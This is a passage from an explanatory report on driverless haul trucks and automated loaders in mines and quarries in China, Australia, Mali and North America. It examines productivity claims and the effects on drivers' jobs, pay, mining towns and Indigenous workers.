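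CiDi is unusual in publishing the terms of a productivity test. In 2022, China's National Institute of Metrology certified that nine CiDi driverless trucks produced 4% more output than nine staffed trucks. Both groups worked 16 hours a day in otherwise identical conditions, so the test excluded any gain from longer working days. The test also used far fewer trucks than a large mine does, and queues and traffic stops tend to increase as a fleet grows.

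CiDi puts its rivals' autonomous trucks at 85%, 90% and 100% of a staffed truck's hourly output. It had an interest in showing its competitors as slower, but the figures still suggest that Chinese mines did not need faster trucks to justify automation, and that savings on drivers and longer hours mattered more.

### The cabless trucks at Yimin

In May 2025 the state-owned power company Huaneng launched a fleet of 100 battery-electric trucks without cabs at Yimin, a surface coal mine it owns in Inner Mongolia. XCMG built the trucks to carry 90 tonnes each, and the telecommunications company Huawei supplied driving technology and a 5G-Advanced network, an upgraded form of 5G.

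Mining Technology reports that the mine plans to have more than 300 driverless trucks within three years. Adding 200 trucks would mean five to six a month, slightly faster than Bagdad's four. The work should be simpler in one respect, because a factory can build the driverless equipment into a new truck, but the mine still has to expand its charging, network and loading capacity to match.

A cabless truck depends more on its network. If it stops, nobody can climb in and drive it, so people have to move it by remote control or tow it. Remote driving needs live video with very little delay. CiDi says the delay in its own system is under 100 milliseconds, in which time a truck travelling at 30 km/h moves about 0.8 metres. It puts the delay in rivals' systems at under 150 milliseconds, in which time the truck would move about 1.2 metres.

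Huawei has claimed that the Yimin trucks are 20% more efficient than staffed ones. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures output per hour or per day, how long the hauls were, and whether it includes time spent changing batteries. If the trucks matched the average for those EACON owned in 2024, 100 of them would move about 24 million cubic metres a year, though this is only an estimate of the fleet's likely scale. A record of tonnes, distances and working hours over at least one winter would test the claim much better, since severe cold reduces battery capacity.

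Other mines are trying similar designs. EACON (2026) announced in August that its system was running on a cabless electric truck that carries 136 tonnes, at a State Power Investment Corporation mine in northern China. The truck drives equally well in either direction, so it shouldn't need to turn round before loading or tipping.

### Safety staff and displaced drivers

The main counts of autonomous trucks may include trucks that drive themselves but still have a person on board to take over in an emergency. GlobalData includes autonomous-ready trucks, CiDi counts shipments, and EACON defines an active truck as one in normal operation at a mine, without specifying whether the cab is empty. EACON says it can bring a truck from commissioning to work without a safety operator in three days, presumably at a mine where the maps, network and procedures are already in place.

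The number of Chinese trucks still carrying safety staff is unknown. This matters a great deal for costs, because a truck with a safety operator on every shift needs as many people on board as one with a driver. Cabless trucks clearly carry no safety staff, but they are a small part of the national total.

Information about displaced drivers is similarly scarce. Staffing all of the 3,843 trucks GlobalData reports would take about 11,500 to 15,400 drivers, at three or four per truck. Fewer have probably lost work, since some trucks may still carry operators, some mines were short of drivers, and others bought driverless trucks to expand. Nordqvist reports CiDi's claim that one person can monitor around 100 trucks, four times the ratio at Rio Tinto, so few drivers can expect to move into control rooms.

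Many drivers at Chinese mines work for haulage contractors, who are also among EACON's customers. A mining company that replaces a contractor's trucks doesn't have to redeploy the contractor's staff, and their departure won't appear in its own employment figures.

### Late adoption or policy

Chinese firms took about as long as foreign ones to develop their first products. CiDi began mass production of its mining system in 2022, five years after its founding, and Komatsu and Caterpillar also took about five years from committing to a product to delivering a commercial fleet. But both had tested prototypes years before committing. CiDi could skip that period because others had shown that driverless haulage worked, and it could buy sensors and computers already widely used on other driverless commercial vehicles.

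The difference was larger after sales began. EACON took about four and a half years to go from its first deployment to 1,000 active trucks. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck in April 2026, eighteen years after its first fleet started at Gaby. But Komatsu's latest truck carries 290 tonnes, so 1,000 trucks that carry 90 tonnes each have the same total capacity as about 310 of Komatsu's.

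China's late start can be only part of the explanation for this speed, because every country without driverless trucks in 2020 had the same opportunity. The countries behind China in GlobalData's 2026 ranking are Australia, Canada and Chile, which all had driverless fleets before China's expansion. China also had cheap trucks, several local suppliers, investors willing to cover the suppliers' losses, and dozens of very large coal mines.

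Government targets are another obvious difference, but some evidence suggests that they do not explain most of the adoption. Guanghui Energy, which has the most driverless trucks in GlobalData's 2026 count, is a private firm that the state cannot direct as it does CHN Energy. CiDi's trucks also work in quarries, which the 2020 coal guidance did not cover. These buyers must have expected some benefit beyond meeting an official target.

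Policy may still have indirectly influenced private quarries that buy electric driverless trucks for purely commercial reasons. Orders from state-owned mines helped suppliers improve their systems and cut prices for all buyers, and years of government support for electric vehicles helped make batteries cheap.

Late adoption probably saved Chinese firms years of development. It is much harder to judge how much policy contributed to the rapid spread after 2022, because the 2025 target, cheaper equipment and successful trials all arrived within a few years of each other. Comparing coal mines with quarries of similar size and labour costs would help, since the 2025 target applied only to the coal mines.

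## Underground mines and quarries

The driverless trucks in China, in the Pilbara and at Bagdad all work in surface mines. Underground mines had driverless trucks at least as early. In 2020 Mining Magazine's *Syama's automation surge* reported that Sandvik, a Swedish manufacturer, had first put driverless trucks to work underground at the Finsch diamond mine in South Africa, and that those trucks were thought to be still running after more than 13 years. They must have started by about 2007, before Komatsu delivered its first fleet to Gaby. Yet most automated underground loaders still do only part of their job alone. Quarry roads are much like those of a surface mine, but Caterpillar's first driverless fleet at a quarry started only in 2024.

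### Driving without satellites

Satellite signals do not reach through rock, so an underground machine usually finds its position by scanning the tunnel walls with lasers and comparing the result with a map. This works badly where one stretch of wall looks like the next. *CM-LIUW-Odometry* (2025) describes tests with a robot in a coal mine, where several laser-based methods became much less accurate in a long, uniform tunnel, as did the paper's own system without its wheel sensor. *Deployment of an Aerial Multi-agent System for Automated Task Execution* (2025), which covers drones in an underground mine, reports that dust can also corrupt the laser readings and that narrow tunnels limit how far the sensors can see.

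Borg, Olsson and Svensson (2017), in *Piggybacking on an Autonomous Hauler*, explain that drilling and blasting also shift and deform the tunnels at Kankberg, a gold and tellurium mine in Sweden. The mine's positioning system received a new map once a month, whereas surface mines usually update theirs every day. Borg and colleagues proposed having driverless loaders scan the tunnels as they worked and refresh the map every hour, but this required a fast, reliable wireless network.

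Such networks are hard to build because rock blocks radio signals as well. A few masts can cover much of an open pit, but an underground mine needs antennas along every tunnel its machines use, and more each time it blasts a new tunnel. A machine that goes round a corner from the last antenna can lose its connection and stop.

How much this matters depends on the mining method. International Mining notes that mines usually automate repetitive routes, such as those on a level where loaders carry ore between the same points. LaRonde Zone 5, a Canadian gold mine, takes its ore from a series of large chambers, so the working area keeps moving. According to Sandvik (2021), which supplied the automation system, a specialist checks the production plan every day and programs new routes for the trucks and loaders. The mine said its daily capacity had risen by 10%, but according to International Mining,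 the mine moved only 14% of its ore in automated mode in 2020 and expected 17% in 2021. The machines could handle changing routes, so the remaining obstacle was probably partly economic, because the mine had to prepare each new area before automating the work there.

### Why scooping is harder than driving

A moving loader mainly has to avoid touching things, but to fill its bucket it has to drive into a pile of broken rock whose resistance it cannot predict. It spins its wheels or stalls if it pushes too hard, and only half fills the bucket if it pushes too gently. In some mines a tall column of broken rock also presses down on the pile, and loading points vary in size, according to *Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Salas, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2024). Each scoop changes the pile for the next one. Even human operators differ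 widely in how well they fill a bucket, according to *Continuous control of an underground loader using deep reinforcement learning* (2021).

Salas and colleagues trained a controller in simulation and tested it on a scaled-down loader. It filled the bucket 71% to 94% full, and the loader's wheels slipped less than they did under remote human operators. In *Digging for Data*, Artan, Magnusson and Marshall (2026) used a full-size loader's vibrations to estimate the size of the rocks in a pile. A digging controller could use such estimates to adjust how hard it pushes, but Artan and colleagues have not yet tested this, and note that most research still relies on small machines or simulation.

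*From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) reports three runs of five scoops each without human help. A loader in production digs five scoops in well under an hour.

### Letting a person fill the bucket

Most mines avoid the problem by using semi-autonomous loaders, which do everything themselves except scooping. An operator at a distant console handles that, and can fill one loader's bucket while another drives off to tip its load.

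This arrangement saves most of the labour that full automation would. If a round trip takes five minutes, including one minute of scooping (both figures are assumed), an operator can serve at most five loaders, and perhaps three in practice because machines sometimes arrive together. A mine with three loaders then needs one operator at a time instead of three. Automating the scooping would save only that last operator, and scooping is the hardest part of the job to automate, so partial automation weakens the incentive to automate the rest.

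Moving operators to the surface also lets loaders work when people would have to leave the tunnels, such as during blasting.

Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales, benefited from this compromise. It uses block caving, in which miners undercut the ore so that it collapses under its own weight. Loaders then collect the broken rock from fixed points, so their routes can stay the same for years. Li, George and Plummer, who work for the mine and for Sandvik, its supplier, report that automated loaders handled all of its production in 2015.

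Mining Monthly's *Underground automation leader reaps benefits* reports that output from Northparkes' main cave rose by nearly 20% after the change. Each loader moved 24% more a day, and the cost per tonne fell by 23%. Moving 24% more at the same total cost would cut the cost per tonne by 19%, so the extra output could account for most of the saving. Northparkes made these gains while people were still filling the buckets. The remaining obstacle to full autonomy was technical, and Northparkes and Sandvik hoped to make the loaders fully autonomous within the year.

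Even a block cave has irregular work. In 2017 the mining company Newmont and Epiroc began developing an autonomous production level for a cave where sudden inrushes of material put workers at risk. Epiroc's *Golden hour for automation* explains that automated loaders were not enough, because wedged rocks and oversized boulders could block the loading points. So Epiroc had to develop a system that could also control rock breakers from several manufacturers.

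### Syama's attempt at full automation

The Australian company Resolute Mining tried to automate the whole sequence at Syama, its gold mine in Mali. It designed the underground mine for automation and ordered a full fleet of trucks and loaders from Sandvik. Resolute planned to commission the system in late 2018, according to Mining Magazine's *Sandvik automate Syama underground*. In Resolute (2018), the chief executive, John Welborn, said that automation would make the mine much more productive and cheaper to run than originally planned.

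The technology for Syama's trucks arrived about a year later than planned. The trucks had to steer by laser underground and switch to satellite positioning at the surface, and Sandvik did not officially release the product that did this until December 2019. Resolute's report for that quarter includes a photograph of an automated truck leaving the mine (Resolute, 2020).

Scooping was a bigger problem. In February 2020 the project's director, John Wheeler, told a conference that Sandvik's automatic digging was about 70% effective, up from about 40% at the start. If that means seven in ten scoops succeeded, an operator still had to step in for the other three. Each operator could look after more loaders than before, but the mine would still need somebody at the console every shift.

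Resolute nevertheless claimed productivity gains of 15–20%, according to Freight News' *Autonomous mining operation quantifies productivity gains*. Welborn made that estimate in 2019, when the system was still incomplete, so it is weak evidence about full automation. Despite the problems, the mine's nominal capacity later reached 2.4 million tonnes a year, above its original design of 2.1 million.

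The obstacle at Syama was mainly technical, because Resolute had a suitable mine design and trainable staff before it had equipment that could do the whole job. Wheeler said young Malians learned to run the system faster than experienced loader operators did.

Sandvik has continued to work on automatic loading. Glencore's George Fisher mine in Queensland doubled its fleet of automated loaders from five in 2020 and added three automated trucks in 2024. Glencore's *George Fisher Mine leads the way in underground automation* describes a trial of a newer Sandvik product in which the machines completed whole cycles, including scooping, without human help. A success rate over months of production would show whether the mine can run without remote operators.

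### Anglo American's coal longwalls

A longwall mine gets most of its coal from one very large machine. A cutter called a shearer runs back and forth along the coal face beneath a row of hydraulic roof supports, which move forward as it removes the coal. The shearer's path is repetitive, but the seam rises and dips, rock falls from the roof, and gas can build up.

Anglo American began automating its Australian longwalls in the 2010s. Wakeford, an automation superintendent at the company, recalls in *Mining's digital evolution* that only one mine in the world, San Juan in the United States, was then known to have sustained remote operation. The following figures are the company's own. At its Aquila mine in Queensland, operators in a remote centre ran 42% of the shearer's passes in the first block of coal and more than 98% in later blocks. In 2024 all three of the company's underground coal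 mines in Australia ran from such centres at the same time.

The 98% is the share of passes that operators ran remotely, and does not mean that the machine worked alone. Software now handles some awkward steps, such as moving the roof supports where rock has fallen from the roof. Wakeford counts more than 1,000 improvements to the manufacturers' systems. Maintenance, blockages and unexpected geology still require people. They wear tags underground so that surface operators can stop the machinery when someone is too close.

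Anglo American's main obstacle was technical. One machine produced most of a mine's coal, so the company could spread the cost of each improvement over a large output, but it still needed about a decade to deal with enough of the exceptions.

### Four trucks on a single shift

Quarry trucks work in the open, so satellite positioning is available and networks are easier to build. Epiroc (2026) says quarries have been slow to adopt automation partly because their layouts vary and their conditions are more complex. Caterpillar's *Scaling a Proven Autonomy System to Support New Industries* (2026) adds that staffed and driverless machines meet more often at quarries than at large mines. Even so, Caterpillar's first quarry customer had few reported problems with the driving.

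That customer was Luck Stone, an American crushed-stone producer. It signed an agreement with Caterpillar in December 2022, according to Aggregates and Mining Today (2024), and four driverless trucks started work at its Bull Run quarry in Virginia in November 2024. The preparation took 23 months, slightly longer than at Bagdad, which had eight times as many trucks to convert. For Luck Stone, however, Caterpillar had to adapt its system to a smaller truck and a new industry.

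Caterpillar says the trucks were soon as productive as trucks with drivers. They had hauled 900,000 tons by April 2025, according to Caterpillar (2025), and moved more than 2 million tons in their first year.

That is about 450,000 tonnes a truck, compared with 3.1 million at Roy Hill. Roy Hill's trucks carry nearly three times as much per trip and run day and night. The trucks at Bull Run work 10 hours a day, according to Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem*. These two differences are large enough to explain the whole gap.

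Driverless trucks save much less on labour at a quarry that works short hours. Komatsu's figure of five drivers per truck is for round-the-clock work, whereas a quarry running four trucks on a single shift needs about five drivers in total, including cover for leave. If each driver costs an assumed $80,000 a year and one person on the same pay supervises the driverless fleet, the quarry saves $320,000 a year. At the $1 million per truck assumed in the Pilbara example, fitting the trucks would take more than 12 years to pay off, not counting the cost of the network, which only four trucks would share.

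Quarries have other reasons to automate. They compete with other local employers for drivers, and when one truck in four has no driver, the quarry loses a quarter of that day's production. Caterpillar also lowered the cost for Luck Stone by leaving out software features that Bull Run did not need.

### Heidelberg Materials and Pronto

Pronto, a Californian company, sells a cheaper system that relies on cameras instead of radar and laser sensors and works on different makes of truck. In February 2025 Heidelberg Materials, one of the world's largest producers of building materials, agreed to install it on more than 100 trucks at more than a dozen sites, according to the company's *Driving global synergies*. *Pronto signs deal to deploy 100+ autonomous haul trucks* adds that the work was to take three years and that Pronto would be the exclusive supplier in North America.

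Lake Bridgeport, a limestone quarry in Texas, was the first site to reach regular production. Heidelberg Materials North America (2026) reported in January that driverless trucks there had moved more than 2 million tons in eight months. Moving that much would take about six trucks at Bull Run's output per truck, or eight or nine after allowing for Lake Bridgeport's smaller models. So the fleet was probably less than a tenth of the number in the agreement.

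Heidelberg Materials has since changed the plan. Its *AI at work* describes a rollout at six sites, with about 30 autonomous vehicles planned for 2026 and more than 100 by the end of 2028. The original three-year plan would have ended in early 2028. The new total also includes vehicles other than haul trucks, since the company is testing a driverless wheel loader in Germany.

At least two suppliers besides Pronto are involved in Heidelberg Materials' rollout, although Equipment World's *Self-Driving Cat, Komatsu Dump Trucks Haul 2M Tons at Heidelberg Quarry* (2026) treats it all as Pronto's. Epiroc is adapting its system to Komatsu trucks at a quarry in Western Australia, as a proof of concept. Applied Intuition (2026), another Californian company, announced a deployment at an Australian site that could lead to more. Heidelberg Materials has thus kept its target of 100 but has given itself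 more time and is relying less on Pronto.

Applied Intuition says that older systems often need too much infrastructure for small sites. Its own system runs mainly on the truck's computer, does not need a constant network connection, and is designed for quarries with as few as two 40-ton trucks. Komatsu is also working with TIER IV, a self-driving software company, to develop systems for three truck models, and hopes to deploy them at quarries and construction sites in 2027, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* (2026).

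Bull Run and Lake Bridgeport suggest that driverless trucks can already do a quarry's hauling. These suppliers are targeting quarries that run a single shift and quarries that have only a few trucks. The main obstacle at both is economic, so a cheaper system would help more than one that drives better.

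## Jobs at BHP's mines and in the wider workforce

Automation could replace about five drivers at a quarry that runs four trucks on a single shift, and hundreds at a large mine. BHP, Rio Tinto's rival in the Pilbara, runs 41 driverless trucks at its South Flank iron ore mine, according to Evans. At Komatsu's figure of five drivers per truck, the same number of staffed trucks would need about 200 drivers.

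Jimblebar became BHP's first mine with a fully driverless fleet in 2017, according to Rauso's *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine*. South Flank followed in June 2023. In August 2026 BHP told staff at the neighbouring Mining Area C that it would make some of them redundant as it extended driverless haulage to the eastern part of the mine. Industry sources put the cut at up to about 10% of the mine's 1,596 staff, or 160 people, before allowing for anyone who finds another job within BHP. 32 trucks need roughly that many drivers. BHP called this the final stage of a phased rollout, so the estimate probably leaves out driving jobs lost in earlier stages.

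BHP had plenty of work at the time. Its iron ore output had just reached a record 265 million tonnes for the financial year, and its iron ore earnings had risen 1% to US$14.5 billion.

BHP said it would prioritise finding new roles for the people affected, and that it was telling them early to give them time to choose and train. How many it can place depends mostly on its vacancies. Freeport kept more than 200 drivers at Bagdad at a time when it was struggling to fill jobs there. BHP also has less training capacity than at the start of the year. It had spent around A$300 million on two training centres under its FutureFit Academy, which takes both newcomers and existing staff. Between April and July 2026, it cut up to two dozen trainers, supervisors and office staff at the Perth centre.

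Control rooms can absorb only a small part of a driving workforce. Haslam McKenzie (2023), in *Autonomous mining transforming the labour force*, cites a 2019 claim by BHP that more than half of Jimblebar's control team had once operated heavy vehicles. This gives little information about where most of the drivers went. If the team had 20 members, for example, it would have employed ten or so former drivers, while the fleet might have needed 200. Haslam McKenzie also cites research finding that fewer than 10% of the staff at BHP's operations centre in Brisbane, which serves its Queensland coal mines, had transferred from those mines.

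### Labour-hire workers at Daunia

BHP had made a stronger promise in Queensland. In July 2020 it announced 34 driverless trucks for its Daunia coal mine, some months after announcing 86 for Goonyella Riverside. James Palmer, president of the joint venture that ran the mines, said the decision would cause no job losses. He said everyone then working for the company could keep doing so, including labour-hire workers, who are employed by an agency that supplies them to the mine.

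The Mining and Energy Union's *Beware job cuts in disguise as driverless trucks roll in* (2020) describes a labour-hire worker who lost his job at Daunia the day before the announcement, after three and a half years there. The union said information from BHP's managers indicated that automation would make at least 18 permanent and 45 labour-hire operator positions surplus. BHP planned 34 new roles but would advertise them externally. The union feared that BHP would cut positions before the trucks arrived and give another reason for the cuts.

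BHP's promise and the union's account don't strictly contradict each other. The promise applied to people working at Daunia when Palmer made it, so it didn't cover anyone who had already left. A surplus position also doesn't always mean a dismissal, because the company may offer the worker something else. The union was fighting BHP over the rollout at Goonyella Riverside at the time, and its figures describe a plan, so they don't show how many people eventually lost work.

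The risk seems to fall mostly on labour-hire workers, who held seven in ten of the surplus positions. A mine can usually end an agency placement faster and more cheaply than it can make an employee redundant, and agency workers don't appear in a count of the mining company's own redundancies.

### What researchers expected

Some of the earliest forecasts came from the University of Queensland. *Autonomous and remote operation technologies in Australian mining* (McNab and Garcia-Vasquez, 2011) reported that people in the industry expected driverless trucks to halve the in-pit jobs at an open-cut mine and shrink its workforce by 30–40%. The consultancy Pracsys used a figure of 34% in *Remote mining operations*, which modelled the effects on Pilbara towns for the same university. If halving the in-pit jobs cuts total staff by 34%, those jobs must make up about two-thirds of the mine's workforce.

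Opinions about the effect on jobs varied widely at the time. McNab and Garcia-Vasquez cite an estimate that fully automating haulage would cut the workforce at BHP's Mount Keith nickel mine by 75%, and a Rio Tinto manager who thought there would probably be more people in the mines than before. These were informed guesses, because so few driverless trucks were at work.

In *Exploring the social dimensions of autonomous and remote operation mining* (2013), the Queensland researchers at the Centre for Social Responsibility in Mining predicted slower growth in mining jobs rather than a fall in total employment, because the industry was expanding so fast. One forecast was that the Pilbara would need another 13,600 operational staff by 2018. The centre acknowledged that such projections dated from a boom. It warned that growth could hide the local effects of automation for some years, and that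 low growth could magnify them.

A 2016 study for an intergovernmental forum on mining calculated how cuts of 30%, 50% and 70% would each affect a mine's spending in its host country. *As Mines Become More Automated, What Happens to the Social Licence*, published by IISD, a Canadian think tank that took part in the study, explains that the researchers chose these percentages as scenarios. The results therefore don't indicate whether a 30% cut is more likely than a 70% one.

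Bagdad is a rough test of the 34% estimate, because Freeport converted nearly the whole fleet and has described the effect on staffing. The company removed about 200 driving positions and added about 100 others. The site now has 1,080 employees and 160 vacancies. If nothing else changed, it had around 1,340 positions before the conversion and lost 7–8% of them. Even without the new positions, the loss would have been only 15%. Bagdad processes its copper ore on site, though, so drivers were probably a smaller share of its staff than at the iron ore mines the researchers had in mind.

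Mining Area C is an iron ore mine, and 10% is again much less than the forecast 34%. But the 10% covers only the last stage of the rollout, while the forecast compared a staffed mine with a fully driverless one. A fair comparison would need the mine's staffing before its first driverless truck arrived, adjusted for any change in how much rock it moved.

### How employment grows while driving jobs disappear

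Haslam McKenzie, a professor at the University of Western Australia, concluded in 2023 that the net effect of automation on mining work had been "negligible". She cites census data showing very little change in the workforce and population of mining communities. She attributes this to growing production, scarce labour, and companies usually moving trained staff to other roles.

An example with assumed figures shows how growth can hide a large loss of driving jobs. Suppose a company mines 100 million tonnes of ore a year with 1,000 employees, 300 of whom drive trucks. It makes every truck driverless and creates one new job for every five it removes. Output then grows by 40%, and staff numbers grow in proportion.

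| | Before | Driverless, same output | Driverless, 40% more output | Staffed, 40% more output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 300 | 0 | 0 | 420 |
| New automation jobs | 0 | 60 | 84 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 700 | 700 | 980 | 980 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **760** | **1,064** | **1,400** |

The company ends up with no truck drivers but 64 more employees than it started with, so someone who compares the first and third columns will say that automation did not reduce employment. Someone who compares the last two columns will say that it reduced employment by 336, because the company would have needed that many more employees to expand with staffed trucks.

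The last column may overstate the loss. If driverless trucks made the expansion profitable, or if the company could never have found 420 drivers, some of those 1,400 jobs would not have existed anyway. This is a serious possibility in a region as short of labour as the Pilbara was during the boom.

In this example, output has to grow by 32% before total employment recovers. If automation cut staff by 34%, as the Queensland researchers thought it might, output would have to grow by 52%.

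The driving jobs involved are also few compared with jobs in the whole industry. Australia had 706 driverless haul trucks in 2022, which would otherwise have needed about 3,500 drivers. In *Automation and FIFO*, Thomas cites an estimate of more than 100,000 fly-in fly-out workers in the country, most of them in mining. Growth of a few per cent in that workforce would offset the loss of all those driving jobs.

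Haslam McKenzie's finding is therefore believable, but it doesn't show whether automation has eliminated jobs. The census she cites took place in 2021, two years before South Flank became fully driverless and while Rio Tinto was still converting much of its fleet. Town populations are also a poor measure of job losses because so many workers live elsewhere. If a driver who flew in from Perth lost their job, the population of a Pilbara town would hardly change.

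Counts of fly-in fly-out workers also have problems. Thomas estimates that Pilbara mining had 13,384 of them in 2023, up 400% since 2011. But Rio Tinto says that it alone hosts 11,000 in Western Australia, which would leave very few for BHP, Fortescue and Hancock. The estimate is probably too low or based on a narrow definition, though the number of workers probably did not fall while the companies were opening several large mines.

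New mines can also make automation seem to create jobs. Thomas mentions a report that robots at Gudai-Darri created 600 permanent jobs. About that many people worked on site when the mine opened, and it would have needed most of them even without the robots.

Mining technology rarely changes overnight, so researchers seldom get a clean comparison of before and after (Lööw, 2022). In the Pilbara, automation spread over more than fifteen years that also included a boom, a price slump and a pandemic. Comparing the number of haul truck drivers each year, including labour-hire and contract drivers, with the tonnes of rock they moved would separate the effects of automation from those of growth much better than total employment does.

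### Workers that headcounts miss

Official employment statistics may count a labour-hire driver as working for an agency rather than in mining. The mine owner's headcount also excludes drivers who work for haulage contractors, as happens in China.

Other workers leave more or less by choice. Newmont moved many drivers and drillers at Boddington, its gold mine in Western Australia, into a control room to monitor the machines, but Evans reports that some employees preferred leaving to retraining. These departures are hard to classify, because some employees may have had better offers and others may have disliked the only job available to them.

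Counts of job losses leave out the people a mine never hires. Suppose a company has 200 drivers and 15% of those remaining leave each year. If it stops replacing them, it will have about 123 after three years. It will have removed about 77 driving jobs without making anyone redundant, and the people who lose out are those who would have applied. This is one way for Rio Tinto to automate most of its trucks and still say that nobody has lost a job because of it.

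### Suncor's 400 jobs

In January 2018, the Canadian oil producer Suncor said it would cut about 400 heavy-equipment operator positions over six years as it introduced more than 150 driverless trucks at its oil sands mines (Gordon 2018, *Suncor to cut 400 jobs as it rolls out self-driving trucks*). This was a net figure, with about 500 positions disappearing and 100 new ones being created, according to Global News' *Union outcry as automation eats up 400 oilsands jobs*.

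Suncor expected to create at most two new jobs for every three trucks, whereas Freeport added about three jobs per truck at Bagdad. A larger fleet can share its control room and technicians, but the difference is big enough that Suncor may have underestimated how many people the trucks would need.

The union, Unifor, said it had worked with Suncor to ensure that no permanent full-time employee would lose their job. A union official told E&P, an energy magazine, that between 400 and 500 members drove the trucks and that only 77 would remain, all of them temporary. He said Suncor had begun hiring temporary drivers two years earlier so that it could cut them without paying severance or having to recall them. Suncor said it would retrain drivers to operate other heavy equipment.

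The trucks arrived later than planned. Suncor's *The future of Canadian mining is autonomous* reports a fleet of 91 at its Base Plant at the end of 2024, when the six years were up, and almost 120 after Suncor added more in 2025. These trucks now carry all the ore at Base Plant. According to Suncor's *Wins on our autonomous mining journey*, the company has since started on a second site, Mildred Lake, where it has equipped 19 trucks for autonomous operation and plans to have 70.

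While the fleet was growing fastest, Unifor won an agreement to make 300 temporary positions permanent by the end of 2024. The jobs were for heavy-equipment operators in the mine, the broad group that Suncor had expected to shrink. The union had won only 32 such conversions in the preceding years.

Permanent jobs were a real gain for the 300 workers, and the agreement shows that Suncor still needed many operators. But the forecast of 400 lost positions could still have been right, because making a temporary job permanent doesn't add a job. The union also said that some of its members were still in temporary positions that the agreement didn't cover. Suncor's two accounts of the rollout don't include figures for jobs lost or created.

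Suncor's total headcount would not show how automation affected jobs either. The company cut 1,500 jobs across the business in 2023, according to CTV News' *Suncor says still hunting for cost savings after wave of job cuts*. Its chief executive, Rich Kruger, was also planning to use fewer, bigger trucks, which would need fewer drivers even without automation.

### Cities, mining towns and Indigenous workers

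Automation moves some mining work to cities. Rio Tinto, BHP and Roy Hill put their main Pilbara control rooms in Perth, where skilled staff already live and people who can't spend weeks at a remote site can take the jobs. Haslam McKenzie says Perth and Brisbane benefit most, as they already did from fly-in fly-out work.

The Pracsys model covered two Pilbara towns and assumed that every open-cut iron ore mine within 75 km automated its trucks. Automation reduced a town's employment, population and retail spending in most scenarios, but the town gained when the mines put the control room there. The Centre for Social Responsibility in Mining reports estimates of 113 to 226 direct job losses around one town and 68 to 136 around the other, depending on the extent of automation and the location of the control room.

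The companies mostly chose the capital cities, so what happened was closer to the less favourable scenarios. But Haslam McKenzie found little effect on larger centres such as Karratha and Port Hedland, which have other industries. She thought small inland towns such as Newman and Moranbah were more likely to shrink, though they could also shrink because commodity prices fell or a mine ran out of ore.

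Automation can also reduce what a mine contributes to its host country's economy. In the study that IISD describes, local purchases made up 58% of operating expenditure at mines in a rich country but only 12% at a large mine in a developing one. In the three scenarios, the mines' total contribution to the economy fell by 8.5–19% in the rich country and 6.2–14.1% in the developing one. The rich country's economy was large and diversified enough to absorb the loss, but the developing country's GDP fell by 2–4%. The study used data from only two companies, so its results show a possible scale of loss but can't support a general forecast. IISD expects governments to respond by asking for more in taxes, royalties or ownership stakes. Paredes and Fleming-Muñoz (2021), in *Automation and robotics in mining*, suggest tax transfers and retraining.

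Indigenous workers are more exposed to automation than most. McNab and Garcia-Vasquez report that at one Australian mining operation, half of the Indigenous employees held semi-skilled jobs such as truck driving. Pracsys used a figure of 8% for the Indigenous share of Rio Tinto's mine workforce, with about half of those workers living in the Pilbara. Those who lose a driving job there would have to leave their community to take a control-room job in Perth, and they may not be qualified for it.

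Holcombe and Kemp (2019), in *Indigenous peoples and mine automation*, add that Indigenous employment in mining had reached unprecedented levels, especially in Australia and Canada, helped by local agreements, government rules and company commitments. Some Australian land-use agreements require a company to offer jobs and training to the traditional owners, and truck-driving jobs have been one of the easiest ways to do so. Automation makes these promises harder to keep at a time when they are becoming more valuable.

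This is evidence that Indigenous workers are exposed to automation, but it doesn't show how many have lost their jobs. Mining companies could fairly easily find out and publish what happened to Indigenous drivers at each converted mine, including those who worked for contractors.

Women and older workers may gain from automation, since control-room work is less physical and often close to home. McNab and Garcia-Vasquez note that women made up 23% of staff at Gaby, the highest share of any Chilean mine at the time. But Gaby was also a new mine that could recruit its whole workforce afresh, so the driverless trucks may not explain the high share.

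### Pay and retraining

Thomas gives median earnings in Australian mining as A$2,832 a week, or about A$147,000 a year. Many drivers earn about this much without a degree or a trade, so those who leave the industry will often have to accept less. Drivers who stay may earn more or less than before, depending on their new job and whether they lose any extra pay for working at a remote site. Comparing their pay before and after the move would show which, and mining companies already have the figures.

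Drivers can't always move into the best new jobs. McNab and Garcia-Vasquez cite an estimate that an existing worker needs seven to ten years to become an automation technician, but mines were expected to need these technicians in four or five. Training bodies expected about 1,500 such positions across Australian mining over 15 years, fewer than the roughly 1,800 drivers that Rio Tinto's fleet of more than 360 driverless trucks alone would have needed. Drivers can also apply for other new roles in control rooms and in the pit, but they have to compete with outside applicants, as at Daunia.

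The Queensland centre was also doubtful about retraining because carmakers had spent heavily on retraining traditional operators for automated plants but had trouble keeping them. Mines seem to have done better when the new job was close to the old one. The drivers Freeport kept at Bagdad moved to work such as operating shovels, which used much of what they already knew.

### What the remaining work is like

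Pascoe et al. (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian mine about the change to automation. There was much less truck driving, and the remaining work included mapping the mine, calling trucks in for loading and clearing obstacles. Employees had learned computer skills and had to improvise in situations the system's designers had not planned for.

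These interviews are good evidence of how much human work remains after a fleet becomes driverless. They are less useful for judging how the change suited the workforce as a whole, because everyone interviewed was still employed at the mine, so the interviews missed anyone who had hated the new work enough to leave.

Luleå University of Technology's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (2026) gives a similar picture, with more attention to what workers lose. It summarises a doctoral thesis by Erik Lund, who reviewed earlier research, interviewed developers and followed a driverless haulage system at a Swedish mine. Operators had moved from handling one machine to watching a whole system and stepping in when it failed. They had more responsibility, but Lund warns that the work can become more rule-bound and less social.

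*The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology* (Lund, Johansson and Lööw, 2024) draws on five workshops with people developing automated systems for mines, most of them in Europe. The developers expected people to keep control of many critical functions. But they thought that with fully autonomous systems, people would increasingly help the system do its work, instead of the system helping them as it does today.

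Lund and colleagues connect this with a study of British coal mines published in 1951. Miners had worked in small, self-led groups that understood the whole job. Managers then introduced the longwall method, which spread teams of 40 to 50 men over three shifts and gave each man a narrow task. Productivity fell, although the method was technically more advanced. As far as the companies' figures show, driverless trucks have not lowered productivity, but the history suggests that poorly designed jobs can offset some of the gain from better machines.

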